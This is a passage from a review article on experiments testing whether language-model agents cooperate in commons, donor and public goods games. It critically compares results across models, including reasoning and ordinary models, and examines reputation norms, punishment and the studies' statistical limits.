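| Grok-4.3 | 0.576 | 0.581 |

Only Gemini's change is too large to attribute to chance. The study includes only one model per developer, so it cannot show whether model size matters.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how purely self-interested agents would play the same game. Such agents would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 0.95 times the one before, but at 0.90 times they would drain it and score 0.582, almost the same as Grok-4.3. The models therefore did worse than patient selfish agents would have, so selfishness alone does not explain their results. The cause could be poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate, and the experiment does not distinguish between these.

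### When one agent has more power

In the games so far, every agent had the same powers. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, first had four equal agents draw money from a shared pool that doubled each round, up to 120 dollars. Five of the six main models sustained the pool for 12 rounds in every run, while OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini did so in two runs of five. Borah then made one agent a "king", which moved last and could take everything that was left.

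With a king, GPT-4o still sustained the pool in all five runs, and o3, a larger reasoning model, did so in two. GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini never did. GPT-5 is newer and more capable than GPT-4o, so capability does not explain this ranking. An inability to see the benefits of restraint does not explain it either, because in a separate test all six models chose the sustainable strategy over immediate maximum extraction at least 92 per cent of the time.

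The more of the remaining pool the king took, the sooner the pool collapsed, with a correlation of −0.93 across the six models. This correlation follows partly from the rules, since a king that takes nearly everything ends the game. GPT-4o's restraint may not have been generosity. Borah plots a surviving run in which its king took little until the final round and then took a large share. A selfish but patient king would do the same, because whatever it leaves in the pool can double.

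A leader's influence can also come from its instructions. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) put eight agents in a fishery whose regrowth rate varied at random. GPT-4o had sustained the original fishery every time, but none of its leaderless groups lasted six rounds in this one. When a permanent leader was prompted to value the group's catch as well as its own, 90 per cent of groups lasted six rounds, compared with 63 per cent under elected leaders and none under a leader with a competitive prompt. All the groups used the same model, so differences in capability cannot explain these results.

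### A world with hidden rules

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models in a grid world where agents have to discover some of the rules. Five copies of a model move around a map, each seeing only its surroundings and scoring only the apples it eats. They cannot talk to each other. They play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map and can carry notes from one trial to the next. Each model played on three maps per game.

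In the harvesting game, an eaten apple grows back only if other apples still hang nearby, so a patch that agents strip bare stays bare. Apples are also worth more or less depending on their colour and ripeness. These are the average results when all five agents ran on the same model:

| Model | Points per agent | Points per apple |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 |
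| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 0.69 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 8.9 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.9 | 0.62 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.4 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 0.61 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best, but only part of its lead came from looking after the orchard. Dividing the first column by the second suggests that its agents ate about 16 apples each, while the others ate about 14. The rest came from picking apples when they were worth most, which takes some patience but mainly benefits the picker.

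No team kept the orchard alive for a full trial. Claude's team kept it alive much longer than the others and did best in the second trial. After that, its agents became less patient. One agent, whose rivals were copies of the same model, wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

In the cleaning game, apples grow only while a shared river is clean enough. Agents have to find out which pairs of tools remove which waste, then spend time cleaning that they could spend eating. Most models improved after the first trial as they learned the tools, but in nearly every team, fewer and fewer agents then did the cleaning. In one trial with GPT-6-Luna, one agent ate 39 apples without cleaning, while another cleared 49 patches of waste and ate no apples.

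A team with few cleaners may be dividing the work well, so Guo and colleagues also measured total cleaning. It stayed high for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, whose scores held up or rose. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which looks like free-riding.

The paper concludes that stronger models "delay these failures rather than avoid them". This describes Claude Opus 5.5 well, but the evidence for a general trend is thin. GPT-6-Sol came second in the harvesting game, yet it stripped its orchard early and free-rode in the cleaning game. Gemma 4 31B scored lowest in the harvesting game but did not free-ride in the cleaning game. The models also used different amounts of reasoning, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used none.

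Guo and colleagues then put Claude Opus 5.5 in a team with four other models. In the orchard, it still picked apples at their most valuable stage but stopped leaving any to regrow. Its score fell to the level of the others, and the orchard died as quickly as the other models' own orchards had. At the river, it kept cleaning even after noticing that another agent never did. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. But Claude scored far lower than it had with its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

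Claude's continued cleaning of the river is weak evidence of generosity, because even a selfish agent has a reason to clean if nobody else will. In a separate test with GPT-6-Luna, one agent told to care about the group earned more alongside four selfish agents than agents earned in a group of five selfish ones.

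## The donor game: building norms of generosity over generations

In December 2024, Vallinder and Hughes used the donor game to test whether a group of agents can develop a norm of helping those who help others and pass it on to newcomers. A donor in this game can gain only reputation, whereas an agent that leaves fish in a lake can catch some of them later.

### How the game works

Twelve agents running on the same model start with 10 units each. In every round, the program pairs each donor with a recipient. The donor decides how much to give, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Roles alternate each round. The game lasts 12 rounds, but the agents don't know the number. Each agent's goal, set in the prompt, is to finish with as many units as possible.

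The donor first sees a short record of earlier gifts. Suppose it is round 4 and the recipient is Ann. The record shows what share of her resources Ann gave away in round 3, and to whom. If she gave to Bob, it also shows what Bob gave to Carol in round 2 and what Carol gave to someone else in round 1. The donor sees nothing else that Ann has done.

Each generation plays the game twice, so that each agent is a recipient in one of the two last rounds. The richer half, by average score, then survives. Six new agents replace the others, and each writes its own strategy after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. This continues for 10 generations. Vallinder and Hughes compare this process to users replacing agents that do badly with new ones.

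Vallinder and Hughes say that no agent meets a former partner again, which would rule out direct reciprocity. But roles alternate, so each agent can meet only six of the others, and some pairs must meet again within 12 rounds. These repeat meetings probably matter little, since the donor's prompt does not include who has helped it before.

### What the scores mean

If every donor gives everything, the two agents in each pair start with 10 units each and finish the first round with 0 and 30. The agents with 30 donate next, giving it all to agents with nothing, who then have 60. The amount doubles in each of the 11 rounds after the first, so half the agents finish with 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 units and the other half with none. The average is 30,720.

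Gifts compound, so a modest difference in generosity makes a large difference in the final score. This is the average if every donor always gives the same share:

| Share given | Average final units |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | 3,483 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

### Why rewarding donors is not enough

The simplest reputation rule is image scoring, under which giving improves an agent's reputation and refusing damages it.

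*Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity* (Okada, 2020) explains that the rule harms the agents who enforce it. An agent that refuses to help a free-rider gets a bad reputation for refusing, so later donors refuse to help it. It would do better to give to everyone. Unconditional givers can therefore spread, and once they are common, free-riders can exploit them. A single mistaken refusal can also set off a chain of others.

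A stable norm has to allow justified refusal, so that a donor who turns away a free-rider keeps its good reputation. Observers then need to know the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's action. Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight norms, now called the leading eight, that keep cooperation stable when reputations are public, and all of them allow justified refusal.

Four norms recur in the research on language models. All four approve of giving to a recipient with a good reputation and disapprove of refusing one. They differ in how they judge a donor whose recipient has a bad reputation:

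| Norm | Donor gives | Donor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Simple standing and stern judging are among the leading eight. Justified refusal still causes problems if observers disagree about who is bad, because an observer who thinks well of the recipient will see the refusal as selfish and think less of the donor.

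The record in the donor game gives donors enough information to follow a norm of this kind. If Ann gave Bob little, the donor can check whether Bob had been stingy himself.

### The results of 2024

Vallinder and Hughes ran the game five times with each of three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's societies became more generous on average, Gemini 1.5 Flash's barely changed, and GPT-4o's became less generous in all five runs. Their published summary plots final resources on axes that reach 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. Even the most generous societies ended far below 30,720 units.

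The agents' written strategies show how a group's gifts can rise or stall. One Claude agent from the first generation planned to give 40 per cent at first and then match the average gift in the record, up to 70 per cent. One from the tenth generation planned to start at 62 per cent and then give 19 percentage points more than a weighted average of the gifts in the record, up to 89 per cent. If all 12 agents followed this second rule, gifts would reach the limit within about four rounds.

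A GPT-4o agent from the tenth generation started by giving 6 per cent. It planned to give 7 percentage points more if any gift in the record was above 50 per cent, but never more than 42 per cent. If everyone in a group follows this rule, nobody can give enough to trigger the increase, so gifts stay at 6 per cent.

Vallinder and Hughes describe Claude's strategies as increasingly intricate ways of punishing free-riders and encouraging cooperation. The late Claude strategy above punishes small gifts but does not excuse justified refusal. Suppose Ann gave Bob 30 per cent and Carol had given 50. A donor following the strategy would give Ann about 60 per cent of its resources if Bob had given 80 per cent, but about 46 per cent if Bob had given only 10. Ann would receive less because Bob was stingy, whereas a norm of justified refusal would excuse her small gift to him.

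In another test, Vallinder and Hughes limited the record to the recipient's own last gift. Cooperation then increased less among Claude agents, and Gemini's small gains disappeared. The longer record may have allowed more complex norms, or it may only have shown agents how generous the group was. The averaging in Claude's strategy fits the second explanation better. In *CoopEval*, where reputation is one of four mechanisms, giving agents higher-order information about a co-player's past slightly reduced cooperation.

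Changing the size of the benefit made less difference. Whether recipients got 1.5 or 3 times what the donor gave, generosity still rose in Claude's societies, changed little in Gemini's and fell in GPT-4o's.

### Adding punishment

In another version, donors could also punish recipients by spending some of their own units to take away twice as many of the recipient's. Average resources rose somewhat in Claude's societies, fell sharply in Gemini's and changed little in GPT-4o's. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65 per cent and Claude agents in 0.06 per cent.

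Gemini's losses are easy to explain, since every punishment destroys units on both sides. Claude's gains are harder to attribute to punishment, because 0.06 per cent of the roughly 7,200 encounters in five runs, counting both games in each generation, is only about four punishments. The threat of punishment may have encouraged larger gifts, but Claude's results varied so much between runs that the increase could also be chance.

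### How much five runs can show

Vallinder and Hughes write in their discussion that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities", yet two of the five Claude runs without punishment failed. The first generation gave an average of 44 and 47 per cent in the two failed runs, and 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three successful ones. The authors suggest that a society which starts below some threshold is doomed to mutual defection. That is plausible, but even if starting generosity had no effect, the two failed runs would have the two lowest starting values by chance one time in ten. Vallinder and Hughes plot ten more Claude runs in a supplement but do not report how generously each began.

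It is also unclear what made the successful societies improve. Richer agents survive, so generosity can spread if donors reward it. But new agents also rewrite the advice they receive, and a model might tend to make any strategy more generous in the process. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents often gave more than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents often gave less. They did not run a test that could separate the two causes.

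Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show how such a test could work, using a different task. Their agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions in a market that fined wrong answers. New agents with rewritten versions of successful agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In a comparison group, the program randomly chose which agents to remove and whose prompts to copy. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent, although with ten runs this could be chance. Rewriting alone may therefore produce much of what looks like selection, and the donor game has no such comparison group.

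The experiment tested only one model from each of three developers, so it cannot show a capability trend, and the ranking doesn't suggest one either. A run cost $10.21 with Claude, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini, but Gemini beat GPT-4o. GPT-4o came last here, although it had the best survival rate in the original GovSim experiments.

Vallinder and Hughes conclude that cooperation depends on the underlying model and on the strategies that the first generation happens to choose, and that their results refute the idea that all language models can evolve human-like cooperation. They do not claim that capability predicts cooperation, and they warn that other prompts or games might change the outcome. All three models they tested are now old, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a rerun of the ten-generation game with newer ones.

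### Gossip among reasoning and ordinary models

The closest study to a rerun of the donor game is *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which uses a simpler donation game. There are no generations, no pair meets twice, and donors can only give a fixed amount or refuse. In one version, the recipient then posts a public message about the donor, ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

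Zhu and colleagues worked out when selfish agents would give. Suppose every agent helps only those who have never refused without good cause. A donor who gives up c so that another agent gains b will itself gain b in the next round, when it becomes a recipient. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, giving is in its interest when db is at least c. Without gossip, nobody can reward or punish a donor, so selfish agents refuse. They also refuse if they know which round is the last. The agents in Vallinder and Hughes's game did not know when it would end, which weakens Zhu and colleagues' objection that cooperation was not an equilibrium there because the game was finite.

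The experiments covered four chat models and four that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, with five seeds each. These are the cooperation rates when the agents believed that the game would go on indefinitely and valued each round at 0.99 times the one before:

| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
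| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are by nature no less cooperative than chat models and respond more closely to incentives. The table supports this only in part. With gossip, the chat models averaged 87 per cent and the reasoning models 85. Without it, two of the four chat models also refused every time. In the best controlled comparison, DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning changed almost nothing.

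The reasoning and chat models differed more clearly when the agents knew how long the game would last. The reasoning models mostly refused to donate even with gossip, while some chat models kept giving. When gossiping, the reasoning models mostly criticised donors who refused, while the chat models mostly described the refusal in neutral terms.

These results are better evidence of the agents' skill than of their disposition, because the prompt told every agent that its sole objective was to maximise its own reward. GPT-4o Mini was failing to follow that instruction when it gave 36 per cent of the time without gossip. A model that is generous under an ordinary prompt might look just as selfish as the others in this test.

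### How models judge a refusal

Whether gossip sustains cooperation depends on what the agents praise and blame. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short stories in which one person helps or refuses to help another. The stories stated the recipient's reputation, and the researchers asked the models whether the first person now deserved a good or a bad reputation.

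Nearly all the models approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. They differed most in how they judged people who refused bad recipients. In most model families, the larger and later models moved away from image scoring and towards simple standing. This is the best evidence in the research on reputation that capability matters, because it compares models within families. The exceptions were Google's Gemma 2, which moved towards shunning as it grew from 9 to 27 billion parameters, and the Llama models, which showed no consistent trend.

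Pires and colleagues simulated 100 people who adopt a model's judgements and copy the most successful strategies. When reputations were public, people cooperated about 96 per cent of the time under stern judging, 75 per cent under simple standing, 51 per cent under image scoring and 24 per cent under shunning. Newer models mostly have better norms on this measure.

The ranking changes if each person keeps a private opinion of everyone else. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model close to stern judging, had the best results with public reputations, but cooperation under its norm fell almost to zero with private ones. Norms close to image scoring held up best because they ignore the recipient's reputation, which leaves less to disagree about. Okada, whose model lets only a few players observe each game, finds that simple standing can survive private opinions. So whether the newer models' judgements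 are an improvement depends on how agents share information.

The move towards justified refusal may also not carry over to larger groups. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-person public goods game. Both models are newer than those Pires and colleagues tested, but they mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing, much as image scoring does. According to Wei and colleagues' theory, a good player should withhold its contribution if even one of the other two is bad. The models seldom approved of withholding in that case, even with a prompt explaining that refusal can be acceptable. This may be because withholding a contribution from a mixed group also hurts its innocent member, a problem that doesn't arise in the two-person stories.

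Judging others is a different task from acting on their reputation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) told models that their partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma was cooperative, competitive or unknown. They measured how much of the variation in cooperation this label explained after accounting for the other factors they varied. The share rose from 17 to 39 per cent between Claude 3.5 and Claude 4.6 and from 14 to 24 per cent between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3, but fell from 66 to 25 per cent between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

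The newer models can reason at length before answering, but de Melo and colleagues point out that these models also differ from the older ones in training, size and safety tuning. The experimenters also asked the newer models to explain every choice, which they did not ask of the older models in the main runs.

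## Public goods games: reasoning models that contribute less

The main evidence that reasoning makes agents less cooperative comes from two studies of public goods games, both published in 2025. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used a repeated game in which agents could reward and punish one another. Li and Shirado, in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, mostly used single-round games.

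### What a contribution is worth

In the repeated game, seven agents running on the same model play 15 rounds. Each agent receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and shares it equally among the n members of the group. An agent that contributes c tokens earns

(20 − c) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / n

In a group of seven, an agent gets back 1.6/7 (about 0.23) tokens for each token it contributes, so it loses 0.77 tokens while the group gains 0.6. If every agent contributes all 20 tokens, each earns 32, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. Agents also receive 20 tokens in a second stage, so Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the totals as 52 and 40.

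In a single round, contributing nothing is the only equilibrium. Repetition changes this because the agents can see what everyone contributed in recent rounds, and the printed prompts give the number of the current round but not of the final one. Ignoring the second stage, suppose that all seven agents contribute everything until one holds back, and then all stop contributing for good. If another round follows with probability p, an agent that keeps contributing earns 32/(1 − p) tokens on average. An agent that contributes nothing earns 47.4 tokens in that round and 20 in every later round, or 47.4 + 20p/(1 − p) on average. Contributing does at least as well when p is about 0.56 or more, so patient selfish agents could sustain full contributions.

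### Choosing a group with or without sanctions

At the start of each round, every agent joins one of two groups. In the sanction-free group, members only contribute. In the sanctioning group, members contribute, then see what each of them gave and can spend their second-stage tokens on one another. Spending one token either gives another member one token or takes three away. The agents cannot talk, and the program changes their labels every round, so they cannot return a favour to a particular agent.

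A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, whereas each token spent on punishment destroys four tokens in total. A purely selfish agent that considered only the current round would neither reward nor punish. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues took this design from Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's 2006 experiment with people. By the end of that experiment, about 93 per cent of the players were in the sanctioning group.

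Each group shares only its own pool, so the return on a contribution depends on how many agents have joined the group. An agent alone in a group gets back 1.6 tokens for every token it puts in. In round 14, one agent running on OpenAI's o1-preview calculated that a sole member would earn 52 tokens by contributing everything.

### The contributions

The table shows averages over all rounds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran each model five times, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which they ran once because of the cost.

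| Model | Type | Contribution (of 20) | Payoff per round | Chose sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 46.8 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 41.4 | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 45.7 | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 48.1 | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 | 100% |
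| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 43.5 | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 39.8 | 28.0% |

Every ordinary model contributed more on average than every reasoning model. The people in the 2006 experiment contributed 18.3 tokens, which only Llama-3.3-70B matched. The o1-mini agents gave five tokens or fewer 69 per cent of the time, while the ordinary models' agents never gave so little.

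However, all the reasoning models come from OpenAI, while the ordinary ones come from three developers. The gap in contributions between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini could therefore reflect differences between Meta's training and OpenAI's as well as the effect of reasoning. The gap is smaller among OpenAI's models, where GPT-4o contributed only about one token more than o3-mini at high effort.

Payoffs separate the models less clearly than contributions do. Agents running on o1-preview and on o3-mini at low effort earned more than those on GPT-4o-mini, although they contributed over five tokens less. Punishment explains this, because without it the average payoff would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 times the average contribution. GPT-4o's agents almost never punished and earned almost exactly that amount. GPT-4o-mini's agents earned 7.5 tokens less than the formula gives, which implies that each spent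 nearly two tokens a round on punishment.

### The reasons agents gave

The agents wrote a short justification for each decision, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort these into 15 categories, which could overlap. When deciding how much to contribute, the ordinary models' agents appealed to cooperation in 91.5 per cent of cases, compared with 28.1 per cent for o1-mini's agents. The o1-mini agents cited equilibrium or rational self-interest in 35.9 per cent of cases and free-riding in 28.3 per cent, compared with 3.6 and 0.1 per cent for the ordinary models.

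The ordinary models' agents also talked about their own payoffs, and did so more often than o1-mini's (84.5 per cent against 50.7). One Llama-3.3-70B agent wrote that contributing all 20 tokens would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". This is wrong if we count only the returns from the pool, since the agent loses 0.77 tokens on each one it contributes. It could still come out ahead if the others rewarded it for contributing, which the agent also mentioned. But some of the ordinary models' apparent generosity may be miscalculation. In this game, unlike in the fishery, a model that picks a large round number without thinking looks cooperative.

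Not all the o1-mini agents started as free-riders. One joined the sanctioning group in round 1 and contributed 10 tokens, explaining that this would foster cooperation. The other members punished it so heavily that it ended the round with about −10.7 tokens. It moved to the sanction-free group, contributed nothing in round 2 and was still free-riding there in round 10. Its written reasons cite both the punishment and the gains from free-riding, so it did not defect out of calculation alone.

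### More reasoning effort, larger contributions

The study's only comparison of one model at different levels of reasoning contradicts its main finding. As o3-mini's reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens.

These averages combine different kinds of behaviour. One agent at medium effort contributed exactly 10 tokens in all 15 rounds. In round 1 it said this balanced its own benefit with the group's, and in later rounds it said that 10 tokens kept to the group's norm. Contributing half neither maximises an agent's own payoff in a single round nor produces the best outcome for the group. At high effort, the agents gave at least 15 tokens 66 per cent of the time and at most 5 tokens 30 per cent of the time. The high-effort setting was run only once, so the last step of the rise could be due to chance.

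The average payoff fell from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0 tokens over the same three settings. Larger contributions should have raised the payoff, so punishment must have more than cancelled the gain. The shortfall implies that agents spent about 0.5, 1.3 and 2.6 tokens each per round on punishment. At high effort, they would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished.

Two later studies also found that punishment does little good among language-model agents, although the option to punish raises contributions among people. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the option lowered final contributions in four of nine models. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Two Qwen3 models never punished, and their contributions did not change. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural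 Games* (2026), agents punished the wrong members, and the option to punish did not increase cooperation at any model size. An agent's willingness to pay to punish others is therefore poor evidence that it will help the group.

### A single round

Li and Shirado used a simpler game. Each of four players starts with 100 points and either contributes all of them or keeps them. The experimenters double the contributions and split them equally, so each contribution returns 50 points to every player, including the contributor. Everyone ends with 200 points if all contribute and 100 if nobody does, while a lone free-rider ends with 250.

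The first test used only GPT-4o. Asking it to reason in steps before choosing lowered its cooperation rate from 96 to 33 per cent, as noted earlier. Most of the fall came within the first five or six steps, and further steps did not reverse it. In a separate condition, Li and Shirado let GPT-4o answer, then asked it to reflect on its response, consider the outcomes and answer again. This reduced cooperation by 57.7 per cent.

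GPT-4o sometimes made self-interest a goal in its reasoning, even though the prompt contained no instruction to be selfish. In one five-step chain, it compared the outcomes of cooperating and defecting, and its last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest.

Li and Shirado then compared four ordinary models with reasoning counterparts from the same developers, running 100 trials of each game. The last column shows results from the dictator game, in which a player with 100 points decides how many to give to a partner who has none.

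| Without and with reasoning | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma | Share given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% and 20% | 95% and 16% | 49.6% and 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% and 2% | 96% and 3% | 47.3% and 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% and 0% | 3% and 0% | 48.8% and 27.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99% and 93% | 100% and 96% | 41.0% and 32.1% |

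Reasoning models contributed less in all 12 comparisons, which is hard to attribute to chance. The size of the difference varied greatly: contributions fell almost to zero with reasoning in the Gemini pair, but by only six percentage points in the Claude pair. Only the Claude pair compares a single model with reasoning switched off and on. The other pairs are separately released models, which may differ in more than reasoning.

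Models without explicit reasoning can also defect. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas, although its agents contributed 14.3 of their 20 tokens in the repeated game.

The dictator game is the best of these tests of disposition because the partner cannot respond, so giving cannot be a mistaken attempt to earn more. All four reasoning models gave away less than their counterparts, but they still gave between 28 and 42 per cent, whereas a purely selfish player would give nothing.

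Reasoning also made o1 less willing to pay to punish others. When one participant took points from another, GPT-4o paid to punish the taker in 98 per cent of trials and o1 did so in 59 per cent. The other pairs of models showed this difference less consistently, and DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3.

### Groups that mix the two kinds of model

Li and Shirado also had groups of four agents play the public goods game for ten rounds. They ran 100 games for each possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. The more o1 agents a group contained, the less it cooperated and earned. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents.

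These figures appear to be the group's total gain over the points it received. Each contribution adds 100 points to that gain, so 40 contributions would add 4,000. If this reading is right, GPT-4o agents contributed about 98 per cent of the time and o1 agents about 19 per cent, which agrees with the cooperation rates in the paper. The earnings would then restate those rates in different units and would not be separate evidence of harm.

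In mixed groups with two agents of each kind, GPT-4o started by contributing 95 per cent of the time and o1 20 per cent. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 more, until the group's overall contribution rate settled below 50 per cent. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents in the same group, but less than GPT-4o agents earned in groups made up only of GPT-4o. An owner who wanted the highest score in a mixed group would choose o1, but if every owner did so, they would all do worse.

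Li and Shirado did not tell the agents in advance that the game would repeat, so that the models could not draw on training data about repeated games. This also removed the reasoning models' main selfish reason to cooperate, at least until another round with the same group showed that the game was repeating.

### The textbook-problem objection

In introductory game theory, the standard answer to a single-round public goods game is to contribute nothing. Training rewards reasoning models for solving problems that have a correct answer, so they may treat the game as another such problem. If so, their choices would show how they interpret the prompt, but would be weak evidence of how they would act in a real shared project.

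In the repeated game, a model could easily conclude from the prompts that it should maximise its own tokens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave the agents no goal, so a model has to guess one. The prompt opens by saying that the agent is in "a public goods game", then gives the payoff formula and the agent's running total. When the agent chooses a group, the prompt also asks for the best strategy.

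Models can recognise the game even when the prompt does not name it. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) includes an exchange in which a model received only the rules of a two-player version. The model called this a classic scenario often known as a public goods game, and wrote that a purely self-interested player should contribute nothing.

How a game is presented also affects how models play. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 14 models on realistic stories built on the prisoner's dilemma and on chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down. Adding explicit payoff numbers to the stories raised the share of equilibrium choices by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share of choices that were best for everyone by 10.6 points. With the story removed from 490 prisoner's dilemmas and only the payoffs left, models chose the equilibrium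 about 91 per cent of the time.

A stated goal may matter even more. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of Li and Shirado's single-round games, but free-rode about 80 per cent of the time in *CoopEval*'s three-player version, although a contributor gets back half of what it gives in both games. Unlike Li and Shirado, *CoopEval* told GPT-4o to maximise its own points and to reason before answering. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes, but it shows that the same model can behave very differently without new training.

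### The reply from the robustness checks

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the rules for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini to test whether their result depended on the set-up. They ran each variation once.

| Variation | Llama-3.3-70B gave | o1-mini gave |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 93.5% | 26.9% |
| Multiplier of 1.2 | 93.7% | 19.8% |
| Multiplier of 2.5 | 94.0% | 7.1% |
| Weaker punishment | 94.0% | 30.7% |
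| More expensive punishment | 92.3% | 16.7% |
| 10 tokens a round | 94.7% | 49.6% |
| 40 tokens a round | 85.8% | 15.1% |

Llama-3.3-70B always contributed far more than o1-mini, so the gap does not depend on one choice of numbers. But this does not answer the textbook objection, because in a single round with all seven agents in one group, a selfish agent would contribute nothing in every row.

The results in o1-mini's column give the objection some support. An agent that weighed the benefit to the group against its own cost would probably contribute more when the multiplier is higher, as all three models did in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025). But o1-mini contributed least at the highest multiplier, although this could be chance because there was only one run. It also gave about five or six tokens whether it had 10, 20 or 40 to spend, which suggests that it took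 little account of the stakes.

In a more relevant check, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues replaced the technical description with a story about a community project, in which agents invest and choose between an "independent" and an "accountable" group. Llama-3.3-70B played as before, but o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer in 45.7 per cent of decisions, down from 69.3 per cent. They conclude that the phrasing did not significantly alter the core behaviour, since o1-mini still contributed much less than Llama.

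That is a fair point about the gap, but rewording the game as a story removed about a third of o1-mini's free-riding. The story kept the payoff formula, so a model could still recognise the game. Agents also read that their earnings depended on how well the group collaborated, which may have encouraged them to contribute. This test therefore cannot show how much of the free-riding came from recognising the game.

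Even if the objection is right, the result matters for anyone deploying such agents, because a model that treats a shared project as a textbook exercise will still free-ride on it. The model may also be using the wrong textbook answer, since contributing nothing is the answer for a single round and the agents played 15. The o1-mini groups earned slightly less than the 40 tokens they would have had by doing nothing, while GPT-4o's groups earned 48. Agents that were good at pursuing their own long-term interest should have earned more than the o1-mini groups did.

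The objection is weakest for the dictator game. The selfish answer there, to keep everything, is just as well known, but the reasoning models moved from an even split towards it and stopped well short.

### Later tests

More recent comparisons do not show a consistent effect of reasoning. Affonso tested models on ten cooperation games, three of them public goods games. Turning on reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average cooperation rate across the ten games only from 28.5 to 26.5 per cent, and barely changed Claude Haiku 4.5's. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3 (36.6 per cent against 31.0), whereas Li and Shirado found the opposite. Most of Affonso's games last ten rounds, which gives a reasoning model an incentive to cooperate that it would not have in a single round.

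The gradual collapse of contributions in o1-mini's groups also seems unusual among models. Of the 11 models with complete results in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, seven contributed more at the end of the public goods game than at the start, three contributed the same amount and only one contributed less. People usually contribute less as the game goes on.

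Newer models may show the influence of reasoning even when it is switched off. Those in *CoopEval* defected in single-round games with or without reasoning, and the researchers speculate that developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models. If so, the contrast between GPT-4o and o1 reflected a difference between two generations of training, and that difference has since narrowed.

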